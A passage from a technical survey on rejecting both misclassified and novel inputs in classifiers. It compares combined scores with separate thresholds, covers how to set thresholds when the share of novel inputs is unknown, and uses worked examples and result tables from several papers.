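The numbers θ, a and b are learned. With a = 0, the formula is the ordinary sigmoid, which can rise to 1. The maximum should be lower because the wild data are a mixture, so even an input that is certainly in-distribution might have come from them. With samples of equal size, the true maximum is 1/(2 − ρ), or 0.667 when half the wild data are novel. Learning a sets this maximum in the corrected sigmoid and also gives an estimate of ρ. The formula is exact if the features of in-distribution and novel inputs follow two Gaussian distributions with the same spread.

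POSCOD then multiplies the estimated g(x) by αφ/(1 − α), where φ is the required in-distribution coverage, and adds the result to the estimated r(x). It sets the threshold using only training data.

Narasimhan and colleagues train both parts together, which they call a loss-based estimator. One network outputs the class scores and an extra score s(x). Its loss is the usual classification loss plus a second loss for distinguishing training inputs from wild ones. After training, exp(−s(x)) estimates h(x). To find ρ, they average this estimate over a set of strictly in-distribution inputs, where h(x) should equal 1 − ρ. They then correct for the mixture and use the result in the same rule that they use with feature scores.

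The experiments used a random sample of familiar test images as the strictly in-distribution set. This works only if novel inputs never fall among familiar ones. If half the wild data are novel and a fifth of the novel inputs lie where familiar inputs also occur, the average is 0.6 instead of 0.5. The researchers also suggest choosing typical examples of each class, which should reduce this error.

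### Results on ImageNet

Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using wild data in which half the images were novel. Their risk measure gave equal weight to the selective risk on in-distribution images and the share of novel images accepted, and they computed the area under its curve over all levels of in-distribution coverage. The table gives this area in percent, where lower is better. SSB-hard and NINCO contain near novel images, which resemble those in ImageNet.

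| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| SIRC, feature norm | 17.2 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| POSCOD's density ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| POSCOD | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

The density ratio alone did worse than softmax confidence on four of the five collections because it carries little information about misclassified images. Adding the two scores gave by far the best results, as the theory predicts.

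With equal weights, the area is half the AURC on in-distribution images plus half the amount by which the novelty-detection AUROC falls short of 100%. Softmax confidence had an AURC of about 7% and an AUROC of 72% on SSB-hard. POSCOD still relies on softmax confidence to catch errors, so its area of 6.4 on SSB-hard implies an AUROC of roughly 94%. That result needs a closer look because the SSB-hard images were chosen for their resemblance to ImageNet.

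The likely explanation is that the second classifier had trained on the same kind of images. Half of SSB-hard, about 24,500 images, was available for training, and the test used the other half. Softmax confidence and SIRC with a feature score didn't use any of these images for training. The test is fair for a system that keeps receiving the same kinds of novel input, but it doesn't show what would happen with a new kind.

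The comparison is fairer when both formulas use the same learned ratio. With POSCOD's estimate, the linear blend did better than SIRC on all five collections, scoring 6.4 on SSB-hard against SIRC's 14.3. With ordinary feature scores, SIRC often did better. On SSB-hard, it scored 17.5 with the residual and 17.2 with the feature norm, while the linear blend scored 27.5 and 32.1. The likely cause is again the scale of the feature scores.

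SIRC also scored better than the linear blend in some tests with a learned ratio. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 images as the novel inputs, POSCOD, which uses the linear blend, scored 8.9, worse than softmax confidence at 6.7, while SIRC with POSCOD's ratio scored 6.0. The linear blend improved to 3.7 when the second classifier trained on purely novel images instead of the wild mixture. The in-distribution images in that mixture had evidently made the estimated ratio less accurate.

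In many deployed systems, much less than half of the wild data will be novel. When Franc and colleagues lowered the novel share to 10%, the area on SSB-hard rose to 17.2, hardly better than softmax confidence. On the iNaturalist images, which show plants from classes that ImageNet lacks, it was only 4.5. These figures are probably optimistic, since the values for a 50% share match those the researchers got by tuning the blend on test images. The method can work with few novel inputs if they are easy to distinguish, but it may need a much larger share if they resemble the known classes.

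### When the novel inputs change

Narasimhan and colleagues tested what happens when the novel inputs in the wild data differ from those at test time. In one experiment with a CIFAR-100 classifier, 90% of the wild data were novel inputs from a collection of random images, and the novel test images came from other collections. In another experiment, only 10% of the wild data were novel, but they came from the same collection as the novel test images. The table gives the area under their joint risk curve, with the usual threefold weight on novel inputs. The black-box rule uses the feature norm and no wild data.

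| Novel test images | Different novelty: black-box | Different novelty: learned | Same novelty: black-box | Same novelty: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.223 | 0.289 | 0.196 | 0.221 |
| Places | 0.286 | 0.305 | 0.210 | 0.199 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.226 | 0.209 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.294 | 0.187 | 0.223 | 0.215 |
| Textures | 0.241 | 0.249 | 0.318 | 0.218 |

When the novelty differed, the black-box rule won on four of the five collections. When it matched, the learned rule won on four of these five, despite having far fewer novel images to learn from. The kind of novel input in the wild data therefore seems to matter more than the amount. Mismatched wild data can still be useful, since the learned rule beat softmax confidence on all five collections in the first experiment. It did so again when the novel part of the wild data was photographs from OpenImages,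 and it also beat the black-box rule on two collections.

Some later work includes this mismatch in the problem setup. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) studies classifiers that learn from labelled data and an unlabelled mixture, where the novel classes at test time may be entirely absent from the mixture. A designer with no wild data can generate novel examples instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) does this for text classifiers and reports lower selective risk than existing scores on inputs that closely resemble the familiar ones. Generating examples requires an assumption about what novel inputs look like, so the theorem still applies.

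### Filtering the wild data first

Other recent methods pick out the wild inputs that are probably novel and then train a detector on them. *LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) labels every wild input as belonging to one extra class and trains a classifier on the known classes plus this one. The label is correct for novel inputs, so the network learns them easily, but for in-distribution inputs it conflicts with the labelled training data, so their loss stays high. *LoD* then clusters the wild inputs into two groups by their average loss and presumes that the low-loss group is novel. Clustering spares the designer from choosing a loss threshold, which is difficult without any labelled novel inputs.

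In *Medix*, Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025) compare the median gradient of the wild inputs with the average gradient of the training inputs. An input's gradient describes how the network's parameters would change if it trained on that input. They repeatedly remove the wild inputs whose removal brings the two values closest together, and presume that the removed inputs are novel. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the resulting detector accepted slightly fewer novel images than WOODS, the 2022 method that introduced wild data to this field. The average improvement was 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on CIFAR-10.

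Abbas and colleagues also prove a limit on the share of in-distribution wild inputs that an ideal version of their filter discards by mistake. Apart from a term that shrinks with more data, the limit is ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 11% when a tenth of the wild data are novel and 100% when half are. This is weak support for the method, because any filter that keeps the right number of inputs meets the same limit. For example, if 900 of 1,000 wild inputs are in-distribution, a filter that discards 100 at random can't discard more than 100 of the 900, or 11%.

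Both papers measure how well the detector separates novel from in-distribution inputs, but not whether the system also rejects misclassified ones. Their detectors learn to output positive values for in-distribution inputs and negative values for novel ones. The size of the output need not be proportional to g(x), so a designer would have to convert it into a density ratio before adding it to r(x).

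## One combined score or two separate thresholds

The best rule adds a density ratio to r(x), so a designer who uses it must convert the novelty score into that ratio. The designer can avoid this conversion by giving each score its own threshold and accepting an input only if it passes both. Hendrickx and colleagues cite 1997 work by Frélicot for this approach, in which a system rejects an input if it fails either an ambiguity test or a novelty test.

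### A half-plane and a rectangle

On a graph with g on the horizontal axis and r on the vertical axis, a blend accepts inputs below a sloping line. Two thresholds accept inputs that are below a horizontal line and to the left of a vertical one. Since neither r nor g can be negative, the blend's region is a triangle in the bottom-left corner, and the two thresholds' region is a rectangle in the same corner.

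In the earlier example, a tenth of all inputs are novel, each failure costs 1 and rejecting an in-distribution input costs 0.2. The best combined score accepts an input if r + g/9 is at most 0.2. A wide rectangle might use r ≤ 0.2 from Chow's rule and g ≤ 1.8 from density-ratio rejection. A narrow one, with r ≤ 0.1 and g ≤ 0.9, fits inside the combined score's triangle. The table applies all three rules to groups that each contain 900 in-distribution inputs, so rejecting a group costs 180.

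| Group | r | g | Cost of accepting | Blend | Wide rectangle | Narrow rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately doubtful on both | 0.15 | 0.9 | 225 | reject | accept | reject |
| Doubtful class, familiar look | 0.15 | 0.1 | 145 | accept | accept | reject |
| Clear class, unusual look | 0.05 | 1.2 | 165 | accept | accept | reject |

The total cost is 490 for the combined score, 535 for the wide rectangle and 540 for the narrow one. The wide rectangle accepts the first group because neither score exceeds its threshold, although the group's 135 errors and 90 novel inputs together cost more than rejecting it. No rectangle gets all three groups right, because one that accepts the second and third must allow r up to 0.15 and g up to 1.2, and so also accepts the first.

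The half-plane is better here because the losses from the two failures are added together. It accepts error rates up to 20% when g is 0, 10% when g is 0.9, and zero when g is 1.8. The wide rectangle accepts error rates up to 20% for any g up to 1.8 and rejects every input with a higher g. The two designs therefore differ mainly on inputs with some doubt of each kind. If nearly every novel input had a very high g and nearly every familiar one had a g close to zero, they would make almost the same decisions.

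### When the scores are rough

That argument assumes exact values of r and g. With an ordinary novelty score, the combined score also depends on the novelty score's units. In the plug-in rule of Narasimhan and colleagues, for example, a feature norm in the hundreds makes the novelty term too small to matter unless its weight is very large.

The novelty score can also outweigh the confidence score. In 2024, Franc and colleagues added softmax confidence to ASH, a novelty score that removes most of a layer's activations before computing the logits. On all five collections of novel images, the area under their risk curve for the combined score was within 0.3 percentage points of that for ASH alone, evidently because ASH outweighed the confidence term. On SSB-hard, the combined score's area was 18.7%, worse than the 17.5% for softmax confidence alone.

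Separate thresholds avoid both problems, because each depends only on the order in which its own score ranks the inputs.

Adding a score to a combined rule can make it worse at detecting errors, even when the weights are fitted to data. *ShiftGuard* standardized its scores and fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 76 of which the classifier got wrong. Adding a simple feature distance to softmax confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 92.4% to 88.1%. The test used one network and no novel inputs, so it couldn't measure the distance's main benefit. But combining the scores allowed a weak one to affect the ranking of every image. A separate threshold that rejected only the most distant few percent would have left the order of the rest unchanged.

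Each threshold can also have its own target. In *Learn then Test* (2021), a novelty threshold rejects at most 5% of in-distribution images. For the images that pass, a second threshold controls how many classes the system lists, so that the list omits the true class at most 1% of the time. The method uses 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to set both thresholds, and it meets both limits with 90% probability. It needs no novel images, but it guarantees nothing about how many novel inputs get through. In a test on shrunken ImageNet photographs, it caught more than 99%. The second threshold lengthens the list of classes instead of rejecting the input, but a designer could set a confidence threshold in much the same way.

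Two tests can also show why the system rejected an input, although Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the reason is harder to identify when both tests reject it. A novel input may also lie near the boundary between two known classes, and the reason the system reports may then depend on which test it runs first.

A system can instead reject an input only when both scores are bad. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses this rule to predict robot failures, raising an alarm only when one score indicates unusual observations and another indicates uncertain actions. The rule caught 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a rule that needs only one of the two scores to be bad. It suits robots because they can often handle unfamiliar scenes. In SCOD, however, every prediction on a novel input is wrong, and this rule would accept a leopard that the classifier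 confidently called a tiger.

### The case for two thresholds

Li and colleagues make the fullest recent case for separate thresholds. They argue that a single threshold wastes the specialized scores developed for each task. Their system first checks whether a novelty-detection score is high enough to treat the input as in-distribution, then whether softmax confidence is high enough to trust the prediction.

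To evaluate such a system, they extend two measures for single scores. DS-F1 ("DS" stands for double scoring) combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that are correct predictions, with recall, which they define as the number of accepted correct predictions divided by all in-distribution inputs. For any pair of thresholds,

F1 = 2 · (accepted correct predictions) / (all accepted inputs + all in-distribution inputs)

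DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds reaches on the test set. If a system receives eight in-distribution inputs and accepts seven inputs, five of them correctly classified, its F1 is 10/15, or 67%. The classifier's errors limit the score. The CIFAR-100 network is right 77.3% of the time, so even a perfect rejection rule would reach an F1 of only 87%.

DS-AURC extends the area under the risk-coverage curve, with coverage counted over in-distribution inputs only. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage. Suppose two pairs each accept 800 of 1,000 in-distribution images. With the first pair, 60 of those 800 are misclassified and 200 out-of-distribution images are also accepted, for a risk of 0.26. With the second, 80 are misclassified and 120 out-of-distribution images are accepted, for a risk of 0.22. DS-AURC uses the lowest risk at each coverage and averages the results.

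The table shows Li and colleagues' results from adding a novelty score to softmax confidence. The first row is the ordinary AURC with one threshold, and the others are DS-AURCs. Lower is better in every row.

| Scores | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence alone | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| with nearest-neighbour distance | 0.197 | 0.335 | 0.229 | 0.079 |
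| with Mahalanobis distance | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| with ViM | 0.198 | 0.321 | 0.232 | 0.082 |
| with Gram | 0.201 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.097 |

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the nearest-neighbour score lowered the area by 9% for far novel images but by less than 3% for near ones. DS-F1 for near novel images rose only from 67.4% to 67.7%. On ImageNet with DeiT-B, no added score raised it by more than 0.2 points. With the larger DINOv3 network, using ReAct as the second score raised it from 75.4% to 76.8%.

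Gram, which looks for unusual correlations between features, had the worst AURC of any single score on far novel images for CIFAR-100 (0.549), but it gave the best result on those images when used as a second score. A score that orders most inputs badly can still be useful if its most extreme values reliably indicate novelty, because a separate threshold can use those values and ignore the rest.

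### Improvements that the definition guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that a second threshold never makes either measure worse and present this as an advantage, but it follows from choosing the thresholds on the test set. If the second score is useless, the search can set that score's threshold so low that every input passes, which restores the single-threshold result. Even using random numbers as the second score could not lower DS-F1, so an improvement is not in itself evidence that the second score helps.

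Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gains from adding a second score. Pairing softmax confidence with itself lowered near AURC on CIFAR-100 from 0.2026 to 0.2024, although the second copy added no information. A different but useless score could have a larger effect because it would give the search more freedom. On ImageNet, though, adding Gram or the energy score lowered near AURC by less than 0.001, while adding the Mahalanobis distance lowered it by 0.015.

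More seriously, the search fits the thresholds to the particular novel images in the test. Franc and colleagues measured how much this kind of tuning can improve a rule's results in their 2024 experiments with SIRC. With a density ratio learned from purely novel images, tuning the settings on the test images reduced SIRC's area on SSB-hard from 13.2% with standard settings to 6.6%. The linear blend improved only from 6.1% to 5.9%. Tuned results can therefore be far better than a designer would get in practice, by an amount that depends on the rule.

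One published result also contradicts the guarantee. Using ViM as the novelty score and softmax confidence as the confidence score gave a near DS-F1 of 67.5%. Swapping the two roles gave 47.3%, well below softmax confidence alone. But the rule accepts an input only if both scores pass their thresholds, so swapping the roles cannot change which inputs the best pair of thresholds accepts. The search must have missed good thresholds or mishandled ViM's values. The results are therefore weak evidence about ViM, though Li and colleagues conclude from them that it is a poor confidence score.

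### Carrying the thresholds to new data

Li and colleagues answer part of the objection with a transfer test. They chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 as the novel images, then applied them to a test set whose novel images were MNIST's handwritten digits. They used ReAct as the novelty score. The table gives F1 in percent, where higher is better.

| Rule | Validation (CIFAR-10) | Test (MNIST), same thresholds | Test (MNIST), thresholds tuned on the test |
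|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence alone | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both, with two thresholds | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Two thresholds still beat one after the novel images changed, which the definition did not guarantee. They beat the better single score by 1.1 points. The evidence is modest because it comes from one network and one change of data, with no estimate of how much the scores would vary between runs.

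Reusing the thresholds from the validation images lowered F1 by much more than having a second threshold raised it. Tuning the pair on the test set would have raised its F1 from 26.0% to 31.9%, and ReAct alone with a well-chosen threshold would have reached 30.3%. The confidence threshold was 0.927 on the validation images, but the best value for the test set was 0.371. The validation threshold was probably so high because some novel images closely resembled the known classes, whereas ReAct could reject many of the test digits without a high confidence threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing thresholds needs more work, and suggest generating artificial images to calibrate them.

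### The "double-score" blend

In 2023, Franc and colleagues proposed a "double-score" method, whose name is easily confused with double scoring. It compares a weighted sum of the two scores, s_r + μ·s_g, with one threshold, so its accepted region is a half-plane. Using two separate thresholds gives a rectangle instead. Both designs have two adjustable numbers, a weight and a threshold for the half-plane and two thresholds for the rectangle.

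Franc and colleagues used the method to blend the nearest-neighbour score with softmax confidence on CIFAR-10. The system had to accept at least 80% of in-distribution images and at most 21% of novel images, which came from CIFAR-100. The error rate on accepted in-distribution images was 0.652% for the blend, 0.665% for the nearest-neighbour score alone and 0.676% for softmax confidence alone. The blend therefore made about one error fewer per 4,000 accepted in-distribution images than softmax confidence did. Blending softmax confidence with ViM instead of the nearest-neighbour score did not improve the error rate.

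These results are open to the same objection as DS-F1. The search tried 360 slopes for the line, including those that use only one of the scores, and chose the one that performed best on the evaluation images, so the combined score could hardly do worse than either score alone.

Neither set of experiments shows whether one combined score or two separate thresholds works better. Li and colleagues tested SIRC and the plug-in rule, but not with the novelty scores that did best in their two-threshold system. A fair comparison would give a linear blend and a pair of thresholds the same two scores, tune both parameters of each on validation data, and test them on a kind of novel input absent from that data. The transfer test met these conditions, except that it didn't include a linear blend.

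## Setting the threshold when the share of novel inputs is unknown

In the transfer test, thresholds that suited one kind of novel image worked less well on another. A threshold can also stop working when only the share π of novel inputs changes. Designers rarely know π in advance, and it may change from month to month.

### One rule at four novel shares

Suppose a classifier gets 20% of in-distribution inputs wrong. Its rejection rule accepts 95% of the correct predictions, 50% of the errors and 30% of the novel inputs. Out of 1,000 in-distribution inputs, the system accepts 760 correct predictions and 100 errors, so the selective risk is 100/860, or 11.6%. With κ = π/(1 − π) novel inputs for each in-distribution one, it becomes

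selective risk = (0.10 + 0.30κ) / (0.86 + 0.30κ)

| Novel share π | Share of all inputs rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.02 | 15.1% | 12.3% |
| 0.1 | 19.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.5 | 42.0% | 34.5% |

The risk triples between the first row and the last, although the system treats each kind of input exactly as before.

The best decision about a single input can also change with π, the share of novel inputs. Input A from the section on the best rule has r = 0.05 and g = 3. With the costs used there, the system should reject inputs whose score r + κ·g exceeds 0.2. When π is 0.1, A's score is 0.383 and the system should reject it, but when π is 0.02, the score is about 0.11 and the system should accept it. The decision changes at a π of about 4.8%.

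Some inputs are less sensitive to π. The system should reject B whatever the share of novel inputs, because its r of 0.30 is already too high, and should accept C until π exceeds 60%. A wrong value of π is most harmful for inputs like A, which the classifier handles well but which look unusual.

### Five ways to choose a threshold

| What the designer fixes | What the designer needs | Depends on π? |
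|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of in-distribution inputs accepted (recall) | In-distribution inputs | No |
| Maximum share of novel inputs accepted | Novel inputs | No |
| Minimum precision | Both kinds of input, and π | Yes |
| Maximum share of all inputs rejected | Recent unlabelled inputs | Yes |
| A cost for each outcome | Estimates of r, g and π | Yes |

A recall target is the easiest way to set the threshold. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the designer scores a calibration set of in-distribution inputs and sets the threshold so that, for example, 95% of them pass. This requires no class labels unless the target applies only to correct predictions.

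The calibration inputs should not come from the training set, because a network often scores images it has trained on as more familiar than new ones. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) set thresholds on training data to reject 10% of in-distribution inputs. The detectors rejected an average of 19.4% of new in-distribution inputs across 96 settings with image, text and document data. POSCOD, from Franc and colleagues, also sets its threshold on the training set. Their published results don't test that step, because they chose the threshold for each recall level using the evaluation images.

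A limit on accepted novel inputs doesn't depend on π either, but to check it the designer needs a sample of novel inputs, not just in-distribution data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a bound on false alarms for a similar detector, which looks for unsafe inputs to language models and sets its threshold from safe ones. With 1,000 safe calibration inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags at most 9.3% of future safe inputs, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 inputs, the bound is 6.4%. The paper notes that this bound does not limit how many unsafe inputs the detector misses.

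Precision, the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution, is closer to what users experience. In 2023, Franc and colleagues suggested setting a minimum precision when π, the share of novel inputs, is known. Suppose the system must keep precision at 95% or higher while accepting 86% of in-distribution inputs. It can then accept up to 41% of novel inputs if π is 0.1, but only 4.5% if π is 0.5. If π is 0.02, it can accept every novel input and still meet the minimum.

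A rejection budget suits a system with a fixed number of reviewers. The designer can meet it without estimating π, by ranking recent inputs and rejecting the worst 20%, but the threshold then changes whenever π changes. If half the inputs are novel and the classifier gets 20% of the rest wrong, 60% of all inputs are failures. Rejecting 20% of inputs leaves a selective risk of at least 50%, even with a perfect ranking. If the designer keeps the old threshold instead, the rule in the example sends 42% of inputs to reviewers who have time for 20%.

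Using explicit costs requires knowing π, because the expected harm from accepting an input depends on how likely it is to be novel. Narasimhan and colleagues penalize the share of novel inputs that the system accepts, instead of each accepted novel input. The resulting rule does not contain π, but the designer still has to know π to choose the right penalty. If one accepted novel input is as harmful as one error, the penalty on novel inputs must be 0.11 times the penalty on errors when π is 0.1, and equal to it when π is 0.5.

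### What a recall target leaves out

The 2024 formulation by Franc and colleagues sets a recall target and minimizes a weighted sum of the selective risk on in-distribution inputs (weight 1 − α) and the share of novel inputs accepted (weight α). None of these quantities depends on π, the proportion of all inputs that are novel, because each is calculated within either the in-distribution inputs or the novel inputs. With α at 0.5, the example rule's weighted sum is 20.8% whatever the value of π.

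The formulation is practical when π keeps changing because the weight on g(x) depends only on α and the recall target. POSCOD needs the share of novel inputs in its wild data to estimate g(x), but Franc and colleagues point out that this share can differ from the share at deployment.

However, the weighted sum stays at 20.8% while users' chance of receiving a wrong answer rises from 11.6% to 34.5%, so it doesn't measure the risk they face. A recall target doesn't limit the reviewers' workload either.

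The best choice of α still depends on π. Suppose the system must accept 90% of in-distribution inputs, and the designer wants to minimize total failures, counting both kinds equally. The weight on g(x) should then be κ, so α should be 0.11 when π is 0.1 and 0.53 when π is 0.5. A designer who picks α = 0.5 because it sounds neutral is in effect assuming that nearly half the inputs will be novel. Picking 0.5 is reasonable if accepting a novel input is much worse than making an ordinary error, but the choice should be deliberate.

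### Estimating the share from wild data

POSCOD estimates π from wild data, using the highest possible output of its second classifier, which separates training inputs from wild ones. For samples of equal size, this maximum is 0.526 when 10% of the wild inputs are novel and 0.513 when 5% are. A small error in fitting the maximum can therefore halve or double both the estimate and the weight on g(x) in a cost-based rule.

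The estimate is also too low if some novel inputs follow the training distribution, contrary to the earlier assumption. Underestimating is the dangerous error because the system will then accept too many inputs.

Balachandran uses a simpler estimate that requires no second classifier. It ranks each recent input by familiarity against a reserve of in-distribution inputs. If nothing has changed, about half of the recent inputs should look more familiar than the reserve's median. If only 45% do, and novel inputs never look that familiar, the in-distribution share must be 0.45/0.5, or 90%, so π is 10%. With 4,000 recent inputs, a margin for chance adds about four percentage points, giving an upper limit of about 14%.

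Near novel inputs can also make this estimate too low. Suppose 10% of inputs are novel and a fifth of those look more familiar than the median of the reserve. Then 47% of all recent inputs look more familiar than that median, and the estimate falls to 6%. Changes in the in-distribution inputs usually raise the estimate in Balachandran's data, because new in-distribution inputs tend to look less familiar than the reserve. The upper limit holds if this increase is at least as large as the decrease caused by familiar-looking novel inputs, but the designer can't check that without labels. Alternatively, the designer can set a maximum by policy, such as a novel share of 20%.

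### When the stream drifts

An upper limit on π is enough to keep the system from rejecting too many in-distribution inputs. Suppose at least 800 of 1,000 recent inputs are in-distribution, and the system may reject at most 10% of those. Balachandran's method would let it reject no more than 80 inputs in total, less a margin for chance. Even if all 80 were in-distribution, they would be only 10% of the 800. The argument holds for any kind of novel input, even if the in-distribution inputs have changed, because the threshold comes from the current stream.

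The method met the 10% limit in all 1,695 tests where the in-distribution data had drifted, rejecting only 4.2% of in-distribution inputs on average. In the median test, it caught 67% as many novel inputs as a threshold set with full knowledge of the current in-distribution data.

The guarantee limits how many in-distribution inputs are rejected, but not how many novel inputs are accepted. If 200 of the 1,000 inputs are novel and the system can reject only 80, it accepts at least 120 novel inputs. The limit counts rejected errors as well as rejected correct predictions. If a classifier is wrong on 20% of in-distribution inputs, a 10% limit forces the system to accept at least half of those errors, so a designer using this method for the joint task would have to choose a looser limit.

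Some of the loss is unavoidable without labels. A hospital might start to receive more unusual scans because its scanner is wearing out or because a new disease has appeared. If both causes produce the same unlabelled scans, any rule has to treat them alike. Balachandran proves that a rule that rejects at most 10% of in-distribution inputs when the scanner is wearing out may catch no more than 69% of the novel inputs when a new disease has appeared and 5% of all inputs are novel.

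Letting a detector learn from its own decisions can make the problem worse. Some detectors add the most unusual inputs in each batch to a store of novel examples. When novel inputs are rare and arrive in bursts, most batches contain none, so the detector fills its store with in-distribution inputs and then starts to flag others like them. In Balachandran's tests on such streams with π at 0.1 or less, more than 90% of the store was in-distribution, and the detector's AUROC fell by an average of 16.3 points.

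A safer use of the stream is to monitor the rejection rate. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a test for language-model services that should reject out-of-scope requests. The test keeps a running evidence value that starts at 1, rises with each rejection and falls with each acceptance. Suppose the system normally rejects 14% of in-distribution inputs and the designer wants to detect a rise to 20%. Each rejection then multiplies the evidence by 0.20/0.14, or 1.43, and each acceptance by 0.80/0.86, or 0.93. If the rejection rate has not risen, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs.

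With the rule from the start of this section, the evidence would reach 20 after roughly 28 inputs if half were novel, and after about 250 if a tenth were. Each stream in the *SCOPE* experiments contained only one kind of request, so they don't measure how quickly the test detects a small share of novel inputs. Drift in the in-distribution inputs could also trigger an alarm, but either cause is a good reason to label a sample.

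### Certifying the selective risk

A designer may want to promise a limit on the selective risk itself. Choosing the threshold at which the observed risk on a labelled sample just meets the limit is unsafe, because the search tends to pick thresholds whose observed risk is low by chance. Zhou and Wang (2026) tested this method in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using simulated data with 200 calibration inputs and a 5% limit. The true risk exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

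Selection with guaranteed risk (SGR) corrects for this. For each threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the true selective risk, then picks the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping the bound within the limit. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states that the true selective risk then stays within the limit with a probability the designer chooses.

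Such guarantees need a fair amount of data. Zhou and Wang calculate that with 200 calibration inputs, a 10% limit and 90% confidence, an exact bound can certify a threshold only if the threshold accepts at least 73 inputs with no errors. A looser standard bound would need 380, more than the calibration set contains.

These guarantees also assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. In an appendix, Jaeger and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using SGR to choose thresholds for ConfidNet on ordinary CIFAR-100 images with selective risk limited to 15%. The risk rarely exceeded the limit on new ordinary images, and then only slightly. As the images became more corrupted, the guarantees began to fail, starting with the guarantees that had the lowest confidence level. The classifier's accuracy was 73.3% on ordinary images and averaged 44.9%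 on corrupted ones.

A higher confidence level makes the threshold more cautious, which helped under mild corruption. But the added caution is meant to cover an unlucky calibration sample, and there is no reason to expect it to match the size of a future shift. That test also contained no novel classes.

Zhou and Wang found a similar failure with a detector of AI-generated images. They calibrated it on real images and the output of four image generators, then tested it on three other generators, with a 20% limit on selective risk. The risk never exceeded the limit when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, but always did when it included all three. These images are covariate-shifted, since "fake" is still the right answer. In simulated data with a 10% limit, choosing the threshold for the hardest calibration group reduced the share of failed trials from 27% to 1%,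 but also reduced coverage from 62% to 2%.

A designer can calculate the share of novel inputs above which the guarantee fails. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) rewrites a limit on selective risk as a balance between accepted failures and accepted correct predictions. With a 15% limit, each failure adds 0.85 to the balance and each correct prediction subtracts 0.15, and the total must not be positive. For every 1,000 in-distribution inputs, the rule in the example accepts 100 errors and 760 correct predictions, which gives 85 − 114 = −29. The rule can therefore accept up to 34 novel inputs, each counted as a failure, and stay within the limit. Since it accepts 30% of novel inputs, the limit holds for up to about 114 of them, or a novel share of about 10%.

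### What holds for any kind of novel input

Recall and the selective risk on in-distribution inputs don't depend on novel inputs, so a guarantee on either one holds for any novel distribution and any share π of novel inputs, as long as the distribution of in-distribution inputs stays the same.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) applies the same idea to two known classes. It limits the error rate separately among the accepted members of each class, so the guarantee still holds if one class becomes more common, provided the inputs within each class don't change. The method also needs labelled examples of both classes. Extending it to novel inputs would require a labelled sample of them, and future novel inputs would have to resemble that sample.

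The overall selective risk can have a guarantee too, if the designer is willing to fix a maximum for π and assume the worst about the novel inputs. No rule can accept more than 100% of them, so the risk in the example is at most

(0.10 + κ) / (0.86 + κ)

This comes to 13.7% when π is 0.02, 21.7% when it is 0.1 and 59.1% when it is 0.5. The bound is useful when novel inputs are rare, but it assumes the system detects none of them. To guarantee a risk of at most 15% at a novel share of 0.1, the rule would have to accept no more than 11.5% of the classifier's errors, instead of 50%, while accepting 95% of its correct predictions.

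The designer can avoid these worst-case assumptions by labelling a random sample of accepted inputs after deployment. Misclassified and novel inputs both count as failures, so the designer needs neither π nor a model of novelty. If 75 of 500 accepted inputs are failures, the true selective risk is below about 17%, with 90% confidence. This bound applies only to the mixture of inputs at the time of the sample, so the designer has to repeat the check as conditions change.

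## Training a network to flag both errors and novel inputs

Most of the rules described so far change only how the system uses a trained classifier's outputs. Designers can also train the network to have low softmax confidence on both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs, which would reduce the need for a second score. However, training it to flag one kind of input can make the other harder to detect.

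### Training against novel inputs

Outlier exposure, which also trains on images from outside the known classes, keeps the usual loss on the training images and adds a penalty for each outlier:

loss = usual loss + w · KL(uniform, p)

Here p is the network's set of class probabilities for the outlier, KL measures how far they are from being equal, and w is a weight. For the leopard from earlier, with probabilities of 0.07 for lion, 0.88 for tiger and 0.04 for wolf, the penalty is 0.86. It is zero only when each of the three classes has a probability of one third.

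*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how outlier exposure affects both kinds of failure, using CIFAR-10 and 300,000 random images as outliers. When a WideResNet accepted 95% of in-distribution images, outlier exposure cut the share of novel images it accepted from 40.8% to 3.5%. But when it accepted 95% of its correct predictions, outlier exposure raised the share of errors it accepted from 30.2% to 38.8%.

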